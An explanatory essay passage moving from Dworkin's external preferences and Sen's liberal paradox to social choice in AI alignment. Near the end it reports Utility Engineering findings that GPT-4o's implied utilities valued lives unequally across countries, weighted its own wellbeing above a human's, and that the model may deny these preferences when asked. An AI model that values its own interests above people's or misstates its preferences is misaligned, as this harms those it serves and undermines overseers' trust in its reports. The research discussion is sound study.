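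The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to exclude far more. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern what other people should get. One of his examples is a choice between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose 40 people want to swim, 50 want to see plays, and 20 who will do neither want the pool because they admire athletes. The theatre wins by 50 to 40 on personal preferences, but the pool wins by 60 to 50 if the admirers count. Dworkin called this a form of double counting, because swimmers benefit from their own preferences and from other people's admiration. Racist preferences work the same way in reverse, reducing what their targets receive.

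The philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that nobody in the example counts twice. Each swimmer and each admirer has one preference, and if we ignore the admirers' preferences, they count for nothing. His arithmetic is right, but Dworkin gave a better argument in 1981, about people who love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count double. A planner who satisfies them gives Sarah twice the weight of anyone else, and so abandons the principle that everyone counts equally. The wish to see a group get less than its share conflicts with the same principle.

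But not every external preference is a view about how much others should count. A mother can want her son to be well without thinking that he should count for more than other people. It seems best to include such wishes when measuring a parent's welfare, and to exclude hostility and favouritism when dividing resources between people.

### What is the liberal paradox?

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that preferences about other people's private lives can create a contradiction even if nobody adds people's utilities together. In his example, two people, Prude and Lewd, could read a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude hates the book but would rather read it himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would be even more pleased if Prude had to read it.

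| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Sen asks for a social ranking that respects two modest principles. A minimal liberalism gives at least two people the final say over at least one private matter each, such as whether to read a book. The Pareto principle requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks higher. The ranking also has to work whatever preferences people have. In this case:

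1. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, only Prude's life is at stake. He prefers nobody to read it, so that ranks above Prude reading it.
2. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, the matter is Lewd's. He wants to read it, so Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it.
3. Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle that ranks higher.

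Together these steps rank Prude reading above Lewd reading, Lewd reading above nobody reading, and nobody reading above Prude reading. The ranking is circular, so whichever option we choose, another ranks above it.

Adding utilities avoids the circle by giving up the liberal principle. If each man's best, middle and worst options score 2, 1 and 0, the total is 3 if Prude reads the book, 2 if nobody reads it and 1 if Lewd reads it. The highest total therefore requires Prude to read a book he detests, partly because it would amuse Lewd.

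One reply is that the two men could agree to trade their rights, because if each does as he likes, Lewd reads the book, and both would prefer that Prude read it. Sen doubted that this solves the problem, because each man would be tempted to break the agreement, and someone would have to check that Prude was really reading. A person may also want something without thinking that the desire is a good reason to bargain over another person's private life.

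Robert Nozick objected to treating rights as rankings of outcomes. In his view, Prude's right lets him decide whether to read the book, and society chooses only among the options left after people have exercised their rights. This is a more natural account of rights, and it removes the circle, but the conflict remains because both men still prefer another outcome to the one their free choices produce.

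Sen responded by limiting the Pareto principle, because people's agreement has less force when it rests on meddling in each other's affairs. If we count only what each man wants for himself, Prude doesn't read the book and Lewd does, the option with the lowest total in the simple sum. Someone who builds a utility function for a group must therefore either filter out meddlesome preferences before adding, or accept that a strong enough wish to control other people can override their control of their own lives.

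### Whose values should AI systems follow?

Companies that develop AI systems face many of the same choices. They commonly train language models by having people rate or compare answers, then adjusting the model to produce more of the answers people prefer. Seth Baum, in *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence* (2020), argues that developers can't avoid ethical decisions by letting society's preferences decide how a system behaves. They must still decide whose views to include, how to measure them and how to combine them. Asking society to make those decisions doesn't help, because the developers would first have to decide whom to ask.

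*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that developers should use the theory of voting to decide openly whose preferences a model represents. Suppose 60% of raters like blunt medical answers and 40% like gentle ones. A model that always follows the majority will be blunt with everyone. A developer could instead offer two versions, or look for an answer that both groups find acceptable. But if the raters are mostly young Americans, even a fair voting rule will mostly represent young Americans.

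In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target for AI alignment. They argue that preferences miss much of what people mean by their values, and that people may have no complete ranking of their options. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected could agree on through negotiation. A tutor, for example, should help a pupil learn even if the pupil would rather have the answers. This proposal deals well with meddling and passing whims, but it leaves the question of standing open, because somebody still has to decide who takes part in the negotiation and what happens if it fails.

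A trained model may also favour some people in ways its developers did not choose. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries. They treated the utility of each outcome as varying randomly around an average, and estimated the averages that best fitted the choices. For N units of a good X, such as lives in one country, they then fitted the curve

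U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

with separate values of a and b for each good. The exchange rate between two goods comes from finding the quantities at which their curves give the same utility.

For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, the curves implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. They also gave the model's own wellbeing more weight than that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly. They take the choices seriously because larger models' choices were more consistent. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes, and in open-ended questions these models picked the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

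The formula for the exchange rate can turn a slight preference into a large ratio. If the curves for two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the difference in b divided by a. With a difference of 0.5, the rate is about 1.6 if a is 1, but about 12 if a is 0.2. A small a means the number of lives barely affects the model's choices, just as the number of birds barely affected what shoppers would pay. A ratio of ten to one could therefore reflect a strong bias between countries, or a weak one combined with low sensitivity to the number of lives.

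The form of the question matters too. A model that must choose between two options can't answer that all lives are equal, so any slight tendency shows up as a preference. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the preferences leading models express can change considerably with the format of the question. People's preferences between bets also depend on how researchers ask about them, so this instability doesn't show that the models have no biases. But it does mean we can't assume GPT-4o would trade lives at the ten to one rate if it controlled an ambulance service.

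Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's values with those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and found that this reduced the model's political bias. A language model played the citizens, using profiles drawn from the US census. The assembly therefore did not represent people in other countries, who also use language models.
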